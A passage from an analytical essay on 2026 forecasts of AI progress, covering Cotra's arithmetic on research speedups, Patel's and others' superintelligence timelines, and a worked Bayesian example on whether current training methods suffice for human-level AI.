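1. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. If both used to contribute equally and only the methods improve faster, the contribution from methods must triple for the total to double. If methods used to contribute twice as much, it must grow 2.5 times. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
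2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each new one takes more effort. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary speedup may be about tenfold.
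4. If better models speed up research further, the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

A tenfold gain in labor that only doubles progress resembles the results of the software studies, in which far more code produced only slightly more releases. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, close to her estimate. This is weak support because METR's trial and surveys found that people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. The second step also depends on her simple assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, the same progress requires a larger gain in labor, and further gains in labor will add less to progress.

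Patel (2026) also changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that it will then compress many years of progress into one.

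However, when Patel (2026) answered critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now thinks current models may be able to automate the research that produces better models before they can do many ordinary jobs.

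Other forecasts from the same month show how much the targets differ. Mowshowitz gave his own view in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) and relayed AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo discussed his own view with Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
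|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
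| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's assumes none at all.

These forecasters shared advice and evidence. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Cotra, Patel and the AI Futures Project also all relied on METR's report. Their agreement counts for much less than it would if they had separate evidence. Mowshowitz thought much of the revision was overdue, since six weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

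### Why a date is not a verdict on current methods

None of the forecasts in the table is a probability that current methods suffice for human-level AI, and one cannot work out that probability from the dates.

The date someone forecasts doesn't show whether they think current methods suffice. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 even though he thinks today's models lack important ways of learning, so on his view automated researchers would have to supply them. Someone else might think that current methods will eventually work but that building enough computing power or practice environments will take until 2040.

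An early date for a Superhuman AI Researcher does imply some confidence that current methods, or small changes to them, suffice for AI research, though even that is open to dispute. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how laboratories train models, expects models to surpass people at engineering large training systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models dramatically different in nature. His position comes close to answering whether current methods suffice, but he doesn't give a number.

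### What a bad year should have done to an open mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from 2025 was. Suppose that at the start of the year someone thought it 60% likely that current methods suffice for human-level AI. The odds were then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if current methods suffice) / (chance of the evidence if they don't)

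Unreliable agents in 2025 were very likely, say 95%, if current methods don't suffice. They were also likely, say 80%, if current methods do suffice, because companies might still need years of training and engineering to make agents dependable. With these figures, the odds that current methods suffice fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 1.26, which lowers the probability from 60% to 56%.

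The same failures are stronger evidence for someone who had expected agents to succeed in 2025 if current methods were adequate. If that person thought adequate methods would leave only a 40% chance of unreliable agents, the estimated probability that current methods are adequate falls to 39%.

Now suppose the gains of 2026 were 50% likely if current methods suffice and 20% likely if they don't. The gains then multiply the odds that current methods suffice by 2.5, which raises the probability from 56% to 76%. The table applies the same steps to people who all start at 60% but began 2025 with different expectations.

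| Chance of unreliable agents in 2025 if current methods suffice | Estimate after 2025 | Estimate after the gains of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 79% |
| 80% | 56% | 76% |
| 40% | 39% | 61% |
| 10% | 14% | 28% |

The failures of 2025 counted most against people who had confidently predicted success, so Weil had more to explain than Altman, who had hedged. Someone who had expected agents to be unreliable whether or not current methods were missing capabilities learned almost nothing about the limits of those methods from the failures.

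Even a confident forecaster could instead have responded mainly by expecting agents to take longer. The original 60% might consist of a 20% chance that current methods suffice and work soon, and a 40% chance that they suffice but take longer. Suppose unreliable agents in 2025 were 40% likely in the first case and certain in the second, which averages out to the 80% used above. On these numbers, after 2025 the chance that current methods work soon falls from 20% to 9%, while the chance that they work later rises from 40% to 47%. The chance that something is missing rises only from 40% to 44%.

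### Disputed inputs and linked observations

People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about every number in it. Supporters of the trend view would say that agents with time horizons of an hour or two were almost certain to be unreliable employees, which puts their view in the table's first row. Supporters of the deployment view could say much the same, because they think even capable agents would have struggled in offices that weren't ready for them.

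The 20% chance of the 2026 gains is more contentious. It suits someone who, like Sutskever, expected progress to peter out. Karpathy expected broad, steady improvement, so he might have given the gains a 50% chance even if agents also needed new ideas. The gains would then be equally likely on both views, and the estimate would stay at 56%. If he had given them a 40% chance instead, it would rise only to 61%. People also choose these numbers after seeing what happened, when it is easy to believe that their preferred view had predicted it. Published forecasts such as Cotra's help because they record some expectations in advance.

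The result can also depend on how the evidence is described. "Agents were unreliable" is true of shopkeeping in 2025 but much less true of coding at the end of that year, and "AI improved greatly in 2026" is true of proofs and computer use, while the evidence on messy work is mixed. A fair calculation would use the whole pattern, including fast progress where computers can check the results and slower progress elsewhere. That pattern favors current methods less than the gains alone do, because people who think something is missing expected much of it. The result also depends on what counts as a current method. If laboratories made the gains with an important new algorithm that they kept secret, the gains would show that something had been missing, but also that missing pieces can arrive quickly.

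Finally, the two observations are not independent. The same companies were improving successive models with much the same methods, and the failures of 2025 had already made it less likely that those methods would work soon. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 ignores this, because it assumes that the failures did not affect how likely the gains of 2026 were under either view.

Suppose the gains were 80% likely if current methods suffice and work soon, and 35% likely if they suffice but take longer. Before 2025, the average over those two cases was 50%, as in the calculation above. After the failures, the faster case makes up a sixth of the two cases' combined probability instead of a third, so the average falls to about 43%. The final estimate is then 73% instead of 76%. The correction is small with these numbers, but it would be larger if the failures of 2025 were stronger evidence about the pace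 of later progress.
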